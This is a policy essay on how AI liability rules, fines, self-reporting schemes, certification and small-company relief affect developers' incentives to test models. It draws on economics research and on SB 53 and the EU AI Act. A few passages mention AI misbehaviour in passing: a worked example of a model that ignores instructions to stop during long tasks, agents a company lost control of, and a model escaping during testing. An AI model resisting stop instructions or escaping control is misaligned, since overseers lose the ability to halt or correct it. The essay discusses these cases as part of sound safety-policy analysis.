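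An executive who could go to prison over an accident may insist on tests that cost far more than the harm they prevent. Limiting personal penalties to executives who knowingly skipped a promised test, or signed a false statement about one, would reduce this excess caution, but it would also exempt executives who promised very little testing to begin with.

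## Making sure that penalties do not discourage companies from looking for dangers

A penalty that rises when a company knew of a danger gives the company a reason not to find out. If a model causes harm, a regulator or a victim's lawyer can use records of safety tests to argue that the developer knew about the danger and released the model anyway. A developer that never ran the tests has no such records and may pay less. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but such intent is hard to prove against a company that merely spent too little on testing.

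### How a heavier penalty can reduce testing

Suppose a new model has two flaws, which $20 million of tests would reveal. One is a weak filter that lets some users obtain attack software, and fixing it would cost $5 million. The other is that the model sometimes ignores instructions to stop during long tasks, and fixing this would cost $70 million in retraining and delay. The developer expects the tests to find problems of roughly this kind. Each unfixed flaw carries a 10 percent chance of a $300 million penalty, an average cost of $30 million.

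If the penalty is the same whether or not the developer knew about the problems, the developer runs the tests, because skipping them costs $60 million and running them costs $55 million. The $55 million is made up of $20 million for the tests, $5 million for the filter and $30 million for the stopping problem, which the developer does not fix.

If legislators double the penalty for known flaws, leaving the stopping problem in place after finding it costs $60 million on average, which is still cheaper than fixing it. A developer that tests now faces a total cost of $85 million, so it skips the tests and the filter stays broken too. Tripling the penalty would persuade a developer that had tested to fix both flaws. But its total cost would then be $95 million, so it would still choose not to test.

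| Penalty rules | Cost of skipping tests | Cost of testing | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million per flaw, known or not | $60 million | $55 million | Tests |
| $600 million if known, $300 million if not | $60 million | $85 million | Skips |
| $900 million if known, $300 million if not | $60 million | $95 million | Skips |
| $600 million if known, $300 million if not, plus $100 million for missing tests | $110 million | $85 million | Tests |

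The last row adds a separate penalty for not testing. A regulator can ask to see test records, so the example assumes a 50 percent chance of catching a developer that has none. That adds $50 million to the expected cost of skipping the tests, so the developer goes back to testing.

This remedy works only if the regulator can recognise a bad test. If the developer could avoid the extra penalty by running a $1 million test too weak to find either flaw, it would choose that test, at a total cost of $61 million.

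### Why ordinary liability can reward ignorance

The example assumes that testing does not change the chance of getting caught. When testing raises that chance, a company can lose by testing even if the law ignores what it knew. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, describe how the Coors Brewing Company discovered, during a costly review of its Colorado brewery, that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed the violations to the state, which would never have known of them otherwise, and the state then sought more than $1 million in fines. California's suit against OpenAI similarly draws on the company's own count of the times it lost control of its agents.

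An earlier paper, Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), left this problem out. As Pfaff and Sanchirico explain, investigating a risk in Shavell's model does not make a fine more likely, and strict liability gives companies the right incentive to investigate. A company that must pay for the harm in any case gains by finding the dangers it can remove cheaply, as in the first row of the table.

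Pfaff and Sanchirico analysed the case where investigating raises the chance of a fine. Suppose a flaw does $50 million of harm. A company that has tested for it has a 20 percent chance of being fined, because its files and staff may reveal the flaw, while a company that hasn't tested has a 10 percent chance. With a $250 million fine, the company that tested expects to pay $50 million, which equals the harm, but the company that didn't test expects to pay only $25 million. Doubling the fine to $500 million raises the expected penalty to $50 million for the company that didn't test, but to $100 million, twice the harm, for the company that did.

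A negligence rule solves only part of this problem. The company owes nothing for flaws that would cost more to fix than the harm they cause, so it no longer has to fear finding them. But with a $250 million fine, not looking still halves its expected penalty for the remaining flaws.

Ideally, the article argues, regulators would set two fines, which in this example are $250 million for a company that investigated and $500 million for one that did not. The lower fine applies even if the company neither fixed nor reported what it found. Both companies then expect to pay $50 million, so a company gains nothing by not investigating. But regulators often can't observe how hard a company looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggest inferring it from other evidence.

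One option is to base the fine on how the regulator found the flaw. In one article's example, 30 percent of companies that looked for dangers get caught, mostly through revealing documents, compared with 15 percent of those that did not look, mostly by other means. If the fine is one and a third times the harm when there is a revealing document and eight times the harm when there isn't, both kinds of company would expect to pay an amount equal to the harm, on average. (The article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but the sums only work with one and a third.) This would be hard to defend in public, because most people would want a higher fine, not a lower one, when there is an incriminating memo.

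Another option is to fine a company extra for a flaw it would have fixed had it known about it. This seems well suited to AI, because a regulator's own experts can look for flaws that the developer missed. In the second row of the table, tripling the penalty for an undiscovered filter flaw to $900 million raises the cost of skipping the tests to $120 million, so the developer tests. The extra fine also doesn't add to the cost of finding a problem that is expensive to fix. But the regulator needs to know roughly what each repair would have cost.

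### Making it worthwhile to confess

A regulator can also offer lower fines to companies that report their own violations. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that this need not weaken deterrence. If a developer that hides a breach has a 15 percent chance of a $300 million fine, the regulator can fine developers that come forward $45 million, or slightly less. The average fine for breaking the rules stays about the same. The regulator saves the cost of investigating companies that confess, and those companies avoid the risk of a much larger fine.

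Unlike a company that already knows of a breach, one that would first have to pay for tests to discover it has nothing to report. For Pfaff and Sanchirico's $50 million flaw, the regulator could charge $50 million if the developer discloses it and $500 million if the regulator finds it. A developer that has tested would rather disclose than face a 20 percent chance of the larger fine, and one that has not tested still faces an expected fine of $50 million. However, a company may disclose minor flaws in the hope that the regulator will not look for serious ones.

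*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) examines a related problem, how companies police their own staff. It distinguishes measures that make misconduct harder from measures that make it more likely to be discovered. At an AI developer, restricting which staff can start a dangerous experiment makes misconduct harder, while keeping detailed logs of experiments makes it easier to discover. Strict liability gives the company good reason to restrict access, but it may discourage logging, because logs make the company more likely to have to pay for any misconduct that still occurs.

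One proposed solution is to set a very high penalty and reduce it if the company has monitored its staff, investigated problems and reported them. Even the reduced penalty should equal the harm divided by the chance of detection. If companies that did all this paid nothing, they would have too little reason to avoid risky activities. A developer could then run twice as many dangerous experiments, each properly monitored, without paying for the extra risk.

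### What happened when regulators rewarded honesty

The US Environmental Protection Agency's 1995 Audit Policy waives the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of a violation if a company finds the violation through systematic audits, reports it promptly, and corrects it within 60 days. Companies that meet the other conditions but find the violation in some other way get a 75 percent reduction in that part of the fine. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm, and the agency can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rules. An AI regulator could recover savings in the same way. If a developer saved $100 million by skipping tests and later admitted it, the developer would escape punishment but still have to give up the $100 million.

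Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under the policy from 1997 to 2003. In *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, Toffel and Short (2007) studied facilities covered by the Clean Air Act and found that those that reported themselves were inspected less afterwards, especially if they had good records, and that their compliance improved. But companies chose whether to report, so some may already have been improving. Toffel and Short also suggest that inspectors may be more lenient with companies that have reported themselves, which would make those companies' records look better.

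Later work by Short found that companies that promise to police themselves comply better only under certain conditions, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*. In a 2010 article, Short and Toffel reported that companies were more likely to keep such promises when regulators supervised them closely, and less likely when they had poor records. Self-policing therefore seems to work best alongside inspections.

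Researchers disagree about whether inspections also lead companies to report their own violations. Toffel and Short cite work in which recently inspected facilities were more likely to do so. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy with 551 that regulators had caught, and found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased its use. That comparison could easily miss an effect, because the companies regulators caught had probably been inspected more than average. The paper also found that companies mostly used the policy to admit reporting failures, not illegal emissions. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) likewise concluded that the violations companies disclosed were minor compared with those the agency found itself.

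American states went further than the EPA in different ways, and *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) compares their laws using data on toxic emissions and inspections by industry and state from 1989 to 2003. Laws that kept companies' audit documents out of legal proceedings reduced emissions by about 16 percent in one of its main models, and inspections fell too. Complete immunity for companies that reported themselves raised emissions by about 12 percent. Limited reductions in penalties seemed to lower emissions, most clearly when only small businesses could get them.

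The percentages are uncertain because states did not adopt these laws at random, and Guerrero and Innes inferred the effect on audits from emissions. The difference between a discount and complete immunity still fits the theory, since a company that pays nothing after confessing to a violation has less reason to prevent it.

Cartel leniency programmes offer complete immunity and appear to have worked. In 1993 the US Justice Department began to guarantee immunity from prosecution to the first member of a cartel to confess before an investigation had started, and made leniency possible even after an investigation had begun. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Nathan Miller (2009) counted the cartels that the department discovered in each half-year from 1985 to 2005. Discoveries rose around the time of the change and then fell below their earlier level, which is consistent with the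 programme first exposing existing cartels and then deterring new ones. Miller estimated that the rate of detection rose by about 60 percent and the rate at which cartels formed fell by about the same percentage. These estimates depend on a model, since nobody can count the cartels that stayed secret.

Leniency would probably work less well for AI testing than for cartels. Only the first cartel member to confess gets immunity, so each has to worry that another will confess first. A developer that cut its tests short has no partners who could confess first, though it may have employees who know. Paying whistleblowers could similarly push the company to report itself before one of its engineers does. Price-fixers also know what they have done, so Miller's results are little evidence of whether leniency would get companies to look for unknown dangers.

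### Incentives in the Californian and European laws

SB 53's penalty for large developers that break their own published safety frameworks may reward vague promises as well as modest ones. A developer that promises 500 hours of expert testing for biological weapons risks clearly breaks its promise if it does fewer, but it would almost never clearly break a promise of "testing appropriate to the risk." A lawyer trying to protect the company would probably recommend the second wording.

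The counter-argument is that companies can't make their frameworks as vague as they like. The law lists subjects that each framework must cover, and Morrison Foerster notes that developers must review the framework at least once a year. Anyone can compare the published frameworks, so critics would probably notice if a developer replaced a number with "appropriate", and business customers might ask why.

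Public scrutiny probably prevents some vague promises, but I don't expect it to be enough. A list of subjects to cover doesn't fix the problem either, since a company can cover every subject in general terms. A legal minimum for the amount and kind of testing would help more. Legislators could then make promises above the minimum a reason for a lower penalty if something goes wrong, so that companies don't lose by making them.

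SB 53's reporting duties also depend on what a developer knows. The time limit for reporting a critical incident starts only when the developer discovers it. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A developer that did no assessment would have nothing to summarise, though it might be breaking its framework. The monitoring requirement that OpenAI asked California to add after the July break-in would partly close this gap.

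Under the EU's rules, developers have less to gain from not knowing about dangers. The European Commission can fine a provider of one of the most capable models for failing to test it. Negligence is enough for a fine, so the provider can't avoid one by showing that it didn't know of a danger.

When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider any commitments the provider made in a code of practice or in talks with the Commission about reducing a serious risk. Article 101 does not specify whether commitments should lower or raise the fine. The Commission could reasonably reduce the fine of a provider that kept most of its promises. But if it increased fines for broken promises, providers would have the same reason to promise little that they have in California.

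Article 101 also doesn't mention self-reporting, but Article 99, which covers AI systems, requires national authorities to consider how they learned of a breach, including whether the company reported it. The Commission could publish a fixed discount on fines for model developers that report their own failures, as it does for cartels. Without one, a developer's lawyers have to guess whether reporting a failure would reduce the fine.

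### Trading certification for protection from lawsuits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) proposes a larger reward for good testing. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers against them about once a year. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that earned a certificate could not be sued for damages when a customer misused their model to harm someone else.

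The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent behaviour, or harm from a developer's own use of its models, such as a model escaping during testing. It would not affect fines under other laws. Ball also suggests weaker versions, such as full protection only for accidents with less than $500 million in property damage. Above that amount, courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless victims proved otherwise.

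Ball mainly argues that AI will be a basic technology like electricity, and nobody sues the power company when a customer misuses electricity. He also worries that judges and juries without technical knowledge would set the standards for testing, one unusual case at a time. The comparison is weaker for the most serious dangers, because a developer can test whether its model helps people make biological weapons and train it to refuse, while a power company has no similar control over what its customers do.

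Certification would reduce the incentive to stay ignorant, since test results would no longer expose a certified developer to most misuse claims. But the developer would have little financial reason to do more than the certifier required. If another $10 million of tests would prevent $40 million of harm to strangers, the protected developer would save almost nothing by running them. The exception for recklessness could discourage extra tests, because releasing a model with a known danger looks more reckless than releasing one with a danger nobody looked for. Arlen and Kraakman argue for keeping a large penalty even for companies that do their duty, which is a reason to prefer Ball's weaker versions to full protection.

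Certifiers might also compete by being lenient, since developers would choose their certifier and could leave a strict one. Ball responds that the government could withdraw a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove the protection of every developer it had certified. Careful developers would then have a reason to avoid a lax certifier, because they could lose their own protection after another company's accident.

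The threat to withdraw a certifier's licence is credible if the certifier is small. If one certifier covered most of the industry, withdrawing its licence would expose several of the largest AI companies to lawsuits at once, including those that had done nothing wrong, so the government might well hesitate. Developers could therefore be safer from lawsuits with a lax certifier that covers too many companies to punish. The government would also have to discover that the certifier was lax, which might happen only after a serious accident.

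An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a more direct remedy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied a system in which factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as legal. The researchers randomly selected a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

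Assigning AI certifiers at random would remove much of the competition between standards that Ball wants. A government could keep that competition by letting developers choose a set of standards and then assigning the auditors itself. Checking the auditors' work would be harder than in Gujarat, because it would mean repeating difficult tests on a frontier model rather than sending a second inspector to measure the same chimney.

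## Deciding whether small developers should face lighter penalties

A fine large enough to make a big lab test its models could put a small developer out of business. Lawmakers have responded by reducing or removing penalties for smaller companies. The EU caps some of their fines at the lower of two amounts, while California and New York remove penalties for companies with revenue below $500 million. Whether this is wise depends on what the company makes and what kind of relief it gets.

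### The case for relief

Much of the cost of obeying an AI law is the same for a company of any size, because every company has to read the rules, write a safety framework, set up tests and keep records. If this costs €2 million a year, it takes 20 percent of turnover at a company with sales of €10 million and 0.01 percent at one with sales of €20 billion. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that, after the initial set-up, each risk report should cost a developer little if it already produces test results and safety documents. Large labs usually have these already, while a start-up has to pay for them first.

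Paperwork can also reduce the money available for testing. The German AI Association (2026) cites a small legal-technology company that faced about a thousand pages of rules, more than it could study systematically. The association argues that excessive quality-management requirements use up money that companies should spend on developing products and testing their safety.

Regulators make mistakes, and a mistaken fine does more damage to a small company. If a developer that tests properly still has a 2 percent chance each year of being wrongly fined €15 million, a large lab would lose €300,000 a year on average, while a start-up with €5 million in the bank would have a 2 percent chance each year of closing, or about 18 percent over ten years. Investors might well put their money elsewhere.

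If small developers close or never start, the largest labs face less competition. The regulator also becomes more reluctant to order a dangerous model off the market, because the model's users have fewer alternatives.

### What happened to small companies under the GDPR

The best evidence for these worries comes from the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) estimated that the law reduced the profits of exposed companies by about 8 percent. The loss was almost twice as large for small technology companies, but the study found no significant loss for large ones such as Google and Facebook.

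Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites temporarily shared visitors' data with fewer outside companies. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest of these suppliers, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained share. The increase in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

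A likely reason is that a website can be responsible for what its suppliers do with visitors' data, so it prefers suppliers it trusts to comply. Businesses that buy AI could make the same choice. Lowering a small developer's fine would do little to change that, since its customers would still worry about their own fines.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR led about a third of the apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half. The drop in new apps may matter more, because many of the apps that left probably had few users, but nobody can tell in advance which new app will become popular.

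After the GDPR took effect, young technology companies in the EU also raised venture capital less often, and in smaller amounts, relative to American ones, according to *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021). The study covers a short period, and other differences between the two economies could explain part of the gap.

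These studies measure the combined effect of the law's duties, fines and uncertainty, so they don't show that lowering the maximum fine alone would have helped small companies. Regulators imposed few large fines in the law's first months, so compliance costs and uncertainty about the law probably caused most of the early damage. Lawmakers may also have wanted some of the departures, because little is lost when an app that can't survive without misusing personal data disappears. The same applies to an AI company that can sell a dangerous model only by skipping safety tests.

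### Why the EU extended relief to small mid-caps

In July 2026 the EU extended much of the AI Act's relief for SMEs to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown SME status. According to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), these companies tend to grow faster and innovate more than SMEs but struggle with similar administrative burdens. The lawmakers also wanted companies to be able to grow without suddenly facing the rules for large enterprises. The trade group ACT, whose members had called the rules on high-risk systems disproportionate for small companies, welcomed the changes in *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know as the AI Omnibus Enters* (2026).

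Administrative burden is a good reason for simpler paperwork but a weak one for lower fines. A company that follows the rules pays no fine, so a lower maximum doesn't save it any paperwork. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal behind the law, included both simpler paperwork and lower fines. It estimated total savings of €297 million to €433 million for all its changes but had no impact assessment, because the Commission saw "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". It seems the Commission could have compared higher and lower maximum fines for mid-caps.

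The German AI Association argued for lower fines, pointing out that a €30 million fine is a much heavier burden for a company with €50 million in turnover than for one with €10 billion. It also described a "cliff effect", in which a funding round or a burst of hiring suddenly pushes a company over the SME threshold and greatly increases its possible fine, although its conduct hasn't changed.

Maximum penalties do jump when a company outgrows its small-company status, but usually not right away. Under the EU's definition, a company generally keeps that status until it has exceeded the size limits for two years in a row. A funding round alone doesn't end the status if staff and turnover stay within the limits, unless the new investor takes a large stake.

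The July amendment raised the company size at which the maximum fine jumps, but it did not remove the jump. For a company with €100 million in turnover, the maximum fine for most breaches of the AI-system rules still rises from €3 million to €15 million once the company has had 750 staff for long enough. Setting the maximum at 3 percent of turnover for companies of every size would remove the jump. Lawmakers would then need to base the maximum on something else for labs without sales, such as their annual spending.

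The German AI Association also warned that a fine that threatens a company's survival gives it a reason to hide violations, which is probably true. Reducing fines for companies that report their own violations addresses this problem better than setting a low cap for all small companies, because a low cap also helps those that neither test nor report. A regulator can also let a small company pay over several years, so that a fine it can afford over time doesn't bankrupt it because it is short of cash.

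The association also proposes a fixed period for correcting a first good-faith mistake before any penalty applies. This would work well for a missing form, but a company that skipped a test could wait until the regulator came and then run it at no extra cost. The association would exclude deliberate violations, though regulators often can't distinguish them from honest mistakes. Regulators could at least recover whatever the company saved by delaying, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does.

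### Why sales are a poor guide to danger

The harm a model could do depends on its abilities and how many people can use it, not on the size of its developer. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon does the same harm whether its developer has 40 employees or 5,000. A small company with an efficient training method may build a model nearly as capable as a large company's. If it publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, the model can reach millions of users without bringing in any revenue.

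The German AI Association makes a similar point about which models the EU should treat as most dangerous. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The association wants to drop that presumption and judge models mainly by their abilities and effects, because efficient models can match much larger ones. It also wants lower fines, which is compatible with this proposal if the duty to test depends on the model and the fine depends on the company. But a small developer with a very capable model would then have a demanding duty to test and little financial reason to comply.

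The fixed-cost argument is also weak for the companies that the California and New York laws cover. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 69 million hours on a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At an assumed $2 an hour, that costs about $139 million. Newer chips can do the work for less, but a company that can spend even a third of that can also afford a few million dollars of tests. Lighter penalties make much more sense for a company with €10 million in sales that uses someone else's model to build a program for sorting job applications.

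### What developers of different sizes publish

Exempting small developers would do less harm if they already tested well, but there is little sign that they do. There seem to be no data on testing budgets by company size, so the nearest substitute is what companies publish about their testing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 AI agents and found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft reported the most. For the agents of two younger companies, Moonshot AI and Manus, the index found information on only one of eight safety topics.

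Size is only one possible explanation for the differences in reporting. The large companies that reported the most also train frontier models, whereas many of the other agents came from business-software platforms. The companies behind those platforms mostly described safety as legal compliance and data security, and some of them are very large. A developer may also test a product thoroughly and publish nothing about the tests.

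*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that frontier developers' public reporting on outside audits was also inconsistent, both between developers and within the same developer. It cites analyses suggesting that the quality of reporting has declined.

### Would companies stay below a $500 million line?

A legal line between small and large companies can affect how they grow. In France, many labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found unusually many just below that size and unusually few just above it. They estimated that the rules acted like a 2.3 percent tax on labour for firms above the line and cost the economy between 1.3 and 3.4 percent of GDP, depending on how easily wages could fall. Some firms may have grown past 49 employees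 but under-reported their staff.

An AI developer is much less likely to hold back its sales to stay below the $500 million line in the Californian and New York laws than a French firm is to stop hiring at 49 employees. If crossing the line cost a developer $5 million a year in extra duties and expected penalties, and half of each additional dollar of sales were profit, stopping at $500 million would pay only if its sales would otherwise have ended up below $510 million. A company whose sales triple every year passes through that range in about a week, while a French firm with 49 employees may take years to need a few more.

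The bigger problem is that both laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. Anthropic's sales are on course to grow more than elevenfold in 2026. If a lab with $450 million in sales in 2026 grew as fast the next year, it would sell more than $5 billion in 2027 but still owe no civil penalty under either law for anything it did that year. Using the last three months' revenue, multiplied by four, would close most of this gap.

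A developer could also stay below the revenue threshold by selling through an independent cloud company, under a contract that has the developer record only its own share of the sales. Splitting the company in two wouldn't help, because both laws count the revenue of affiliates. A threshold based on spending on AI research and development, as in the proposed FRONTIER Act, is harder to avoid through such a contract, because a developer can't train a frontier model without spending the money.

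### Who pays when small companies are exempt

When a company is exempt from liability, someone else has to bear the cost of the harm it causes. That cost can be large, as the American Superfund programme shows. The programme, which began in 1980, holds companies liable for cleaning up hazardous waste sites if they owned or operated a site, or produced or transported the waste. Many of these companies were small businesses, and in the 1990s Congress considered several proposals to exempt them.

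*Releasing Small Firms from Superfund Liability* (Dixon, 2000), a study for the research organisation RAND, estimated the cost of exempting small firms from liability for cleaning up hazardous waste sites in the United States. Cleaning up all 1,210 priority sites was expected to cost $36.3 billion. At sites with waste from outside companies, exempting firms with 75 or fewer employees would release 57 to 72 percent of the firms involved and shift between $6.4 billion and $11.8 billion in costs to a public fund, which was financed by general taxes and special taxes on oil and chemical companies.

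Exempting companies by their share of the waste was far cheaper. Nearly three-quarters of the companies that had produced waste at these sites were each responsible for less than 0.01 percent of a site's total. Exempting all of them would cost the fund $49 million to $65 million.

| Who is exempt at sites with outside waste | Cost moved to the public fund per company released |
|---|---|
| Companies with 75 or fewer employees | $98,000–227,000 |
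| Companies with $3 million or less in annual revenue | $54,000–222,000 |
| Waste producers responsible for 1 percent or less of the waste | $36,000–48,000 |
| Waste producers responsible for 0.01 percent or less | $600–800 |

The difference arises because a small company can be responsible for a lot of waste and a large one for only a few barrels. If the fund didn't cover the exempt companies' shares, the remaining companies would pay more. Dixon found that if the fund covered them in full, large companies might even gain, because the estimated shares were higher than what small companies had usually paid.

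For AI, this suggests exempting developers whose models could do little harm, whatever the developer's size. A large bank with a simple email-sorting program would qualify, but a small lab with a frontier model would not. The comparison is limited because most of the Superfund waste was already in the ground, so the study dealt with dividing an existing bill. An AI exemption also affects future harm, because it changes what developers do before an accident.

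### Four kinds of relief

Lawmakers who want to help small developers can exempt them from a duty, simplify the duty, lower the penalty for breaking it, or help pay for the tests. These options have very different effects on testing, though debates about "proportionality" often treat them as interchangeable.

A hypothetical developer would have to spend €600,000 on tests and €400,000 on documents and legal advice to comply fully. If it does neither, it has a 20 percent chance of a €6 million fine, an expected penalty of €1.2 million. The table shows what a developer interested only in profit would do, and it excludes damages and reputation.

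| Relief | Cost of testing and complying | Expected penalty for neglect | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €1 million | €1.2 million | Tests |
| Exemption from the duty | €600,000, for voluntary tests | None | Skips |
| Half as much paperwork | €800,000 | €1.2 million | Tests |
| Maximum fine cut to €1 million | €1 million | €200,000 | Skips |
| Grant for half the cost of the tests | €700,000 | €1.2 million | Tests |

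An exemption leaves a developer with only its ordinary reasons to test, such as protecting its reputation and avoiding lawsuits. It suits products that can do little damage, because testing them might cost more than the harm it prevents and the developer's own judgment is probably good enough.

Simplifying a small developer's duties saves it money without weakening its incentive to test, as long as lawmakers simplify the paperwork and keep the same testing requirements. The EU, for example, has a standard form for small companies' technical documentation. The German AI Association supports the form but warns that it must still require enough information for assessors to do their job.

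Lowering penalties is a poor way to help careful developers, who seldom pay fines. It mainly protects them from the full effect of a mistaken fine, and a right of appeal or a requirement to prove negligence would protect them while weakening deterrence less. Lawmakers can safely lower the fine only to the extent that they also make compliance cheaper. In the example, the fine has to exceed €5 million if the developer gets no help. If lawmakers halve the paperwork and a grant pays for half the tests, complying costs €500,000 and a fine just above €2.5 million is enough.

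Helping small developers with testing costs lowers their burden and keeps their incentive to test, but taxpayers pay for it, including for some tests that companies would have run anyway. Instead of giving cash, a government could pay once for good tests and filters and let every small developer use them. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety in AI, reports that a lack of standard tools makes safety work slower and more expensive. This particularly affects developers that use open models, because most closed models come with some built-in filters. For dangers such as biological weapons, where a start-up can't easily hire the experts, the government could run the tests itself.

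The EU also plans to help through regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test products under a regulator's supervision. The German AI Association says the EU's AI Office can open a sandbox for general-purpose models from 2028, with priority for smaller companies. The association fears that a complicated application process would keep out the companies the sandbox is meant for. It also wants a legal presumption that products comply once they have passed through the sandbox. That would attract more companies, but it would be risky if the sandbox's tests were weak or a product changed afterwards.

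### Small companies that adapt a large company's model

Many small developers adapt a large company's model instead of training their own from scratch. For example, a developer might train the model further on medical records and sell the result to clinics. Lawmakers then have to divide the safety duties between the company that made the model and the company that adapted it.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a weak safety rule can make the final product less safe if it applies only to adapters, the companies that adapt another company's AI model. In this setup, the regulator first announces minimum safety levels, and the maker and the adapter agree on how to split the revenue. The maker then decides how safe to make its AI model. Finally, the adapter either makes the AI model safer or leaves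 the market, in which case neither company earns anything.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number. Each unit of safety in the final product brings in one unit of revenue, because customers value it. Each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes, so large improvements are disproportionately expensive.

If the companies split the revenue equally and there are no rules, each improves safety by 0.25, because any further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The final product then has a safety level of 0.50. Suppose the law instead requires the adapter to bring the product to 0.40 and requires nothing of the maker. If the maker does no safety work, the adapter has to provide the whole 0.40. This costs the adapter 0.16 and brings it 0.20 in revenue, so it stays in the market. The maker also receives 0.20 without spending anything, which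 is more than its earlier profit of 0.1875. It therefore stops working on safety, and the final level falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

| Minimum safety level required | Maker's contribution | Final safety | Maker's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the adapter only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 for the maker only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
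| 0.50 for the maker and 1 for the adapter | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Laufer and colleagues worked out the cases in the first and last rows, and the middle two rows apply their formulas to an equal split. Both companies earn more when rules cover both of them than when there are no rules. Each would like the other to do more, but without a law neither can rely on the other's promise.

In an example from Laufer and colleagues, the law requires a safety level of 0.49 from the company that adapts an AI model, and the adapter and the model's maker bargain over how to split the revenue knowing this. Safety falls only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49, but the maker's share of the revenue rises from half to 88 percent and the adapter's profit falls to zero. A weak rule aimed at small companies could thus hurt them more than it hurts safety. Laufer and colleagues proved that, with costs of the kind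 in this example, there is always some weak rule for adapters that lowers safety if both companies share in the revenue. A rule can't reduce safety if it requires at least the level the companies would have reached without it.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analysed one company that makes an AI model and several competing companies that adapt it. Tsoy found that a minimum safety level for the adapters changes nothing if it is below the level they would choose anyway. A higher minimum makes the final product safer, and the maker does at least as much safety work as before, as long as the rule isn't so strict that companies give up on the product.

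The two models differ mainly in how adapters respond to the maker's effort. In the equal-split example from Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated adapter adds 0.25 whatever the maker has done, so if the maker does less, the product is less safe and both lose revenue. A legal minimum forces the adapter to make up for what the maker leaves undone. Tsoy's adapters already aim for a fixed total. If they want 100 units of safety training and the maker supplies 40, they add 60, and if it supplies 20, they add 80. The maker can therefore leave work to them without any regulation, and a legal minimum of 90 gives it no new opportunity to do so.

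This comes from the assumptions about costs. Tsoy assumes that each further unit of an adapter's safety training costs the same but prevents fewer accidents than the one before, so adapters stop at a certain total. The bargaining also differs from the earlier model, where the companies fix their shares before doing any safety work. Tsoy's maker does its safety work before it negotiates its fee, so it can charge more for a safer AI model.

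Tsoy's assumptions seem more realistic for a customer-service chatbot, whose owner pays for its mistakes and will reduce them to a tolerable level, whoever caused them. But Tsoy considers only smaller failures, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. If someone used an adapter's product to make a weapon, the adapter would bear very little of the cost, so it would have no tolerable level of risk to aim for. The earlier model also fits these dangers poorly, because it assumes that customers pay more for safety, but few would pay to protect strangers.

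Both models assume penalties strong enough that every company obeys, so neither can show what happens when small adapters face lower fines. In both, a minimum safety requirement for the maker doesn't make the final product less safe unless it is so strict that the maker leaves the market. Governments can therefore give small adapters lighter penalties with less risk if they firmly require the maker to test. Adapters would still need some duties, since the maker can't foresee every use and an adapter can remove safeguards.

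Tsoy's results also show that subsidizing adapters makes the product safer when they do some safety work themselves. If the maker already does so much that adapters do none, the subsidy has to go to the maker to improve safety.

Contracts can undo the way the law divides duties between companies. The German AI Association complains that larger companies can use them to pass their compliance duties on to smaller suppliers, which may have no control over how customers use the product. It wants lawmakers to prevent this. Lower fines for small companies would make the practice more attractive, because the same neglect would bring a smaller fine if a small company was responsible.

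## Preventing risky work from moving to companies that cannot pay

A large company that passes dangerous work to a small supplier can also leave victims unable to collect full damages. If the harm exceeds everything the supplier owns, the supplier goes bankrupt and the victims bear the rest of the loss. Lawyers call such a supplier judgment-proof, because a victim who wins a judgment against it collects little.

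### Why a company that cannot pay has little reason to test

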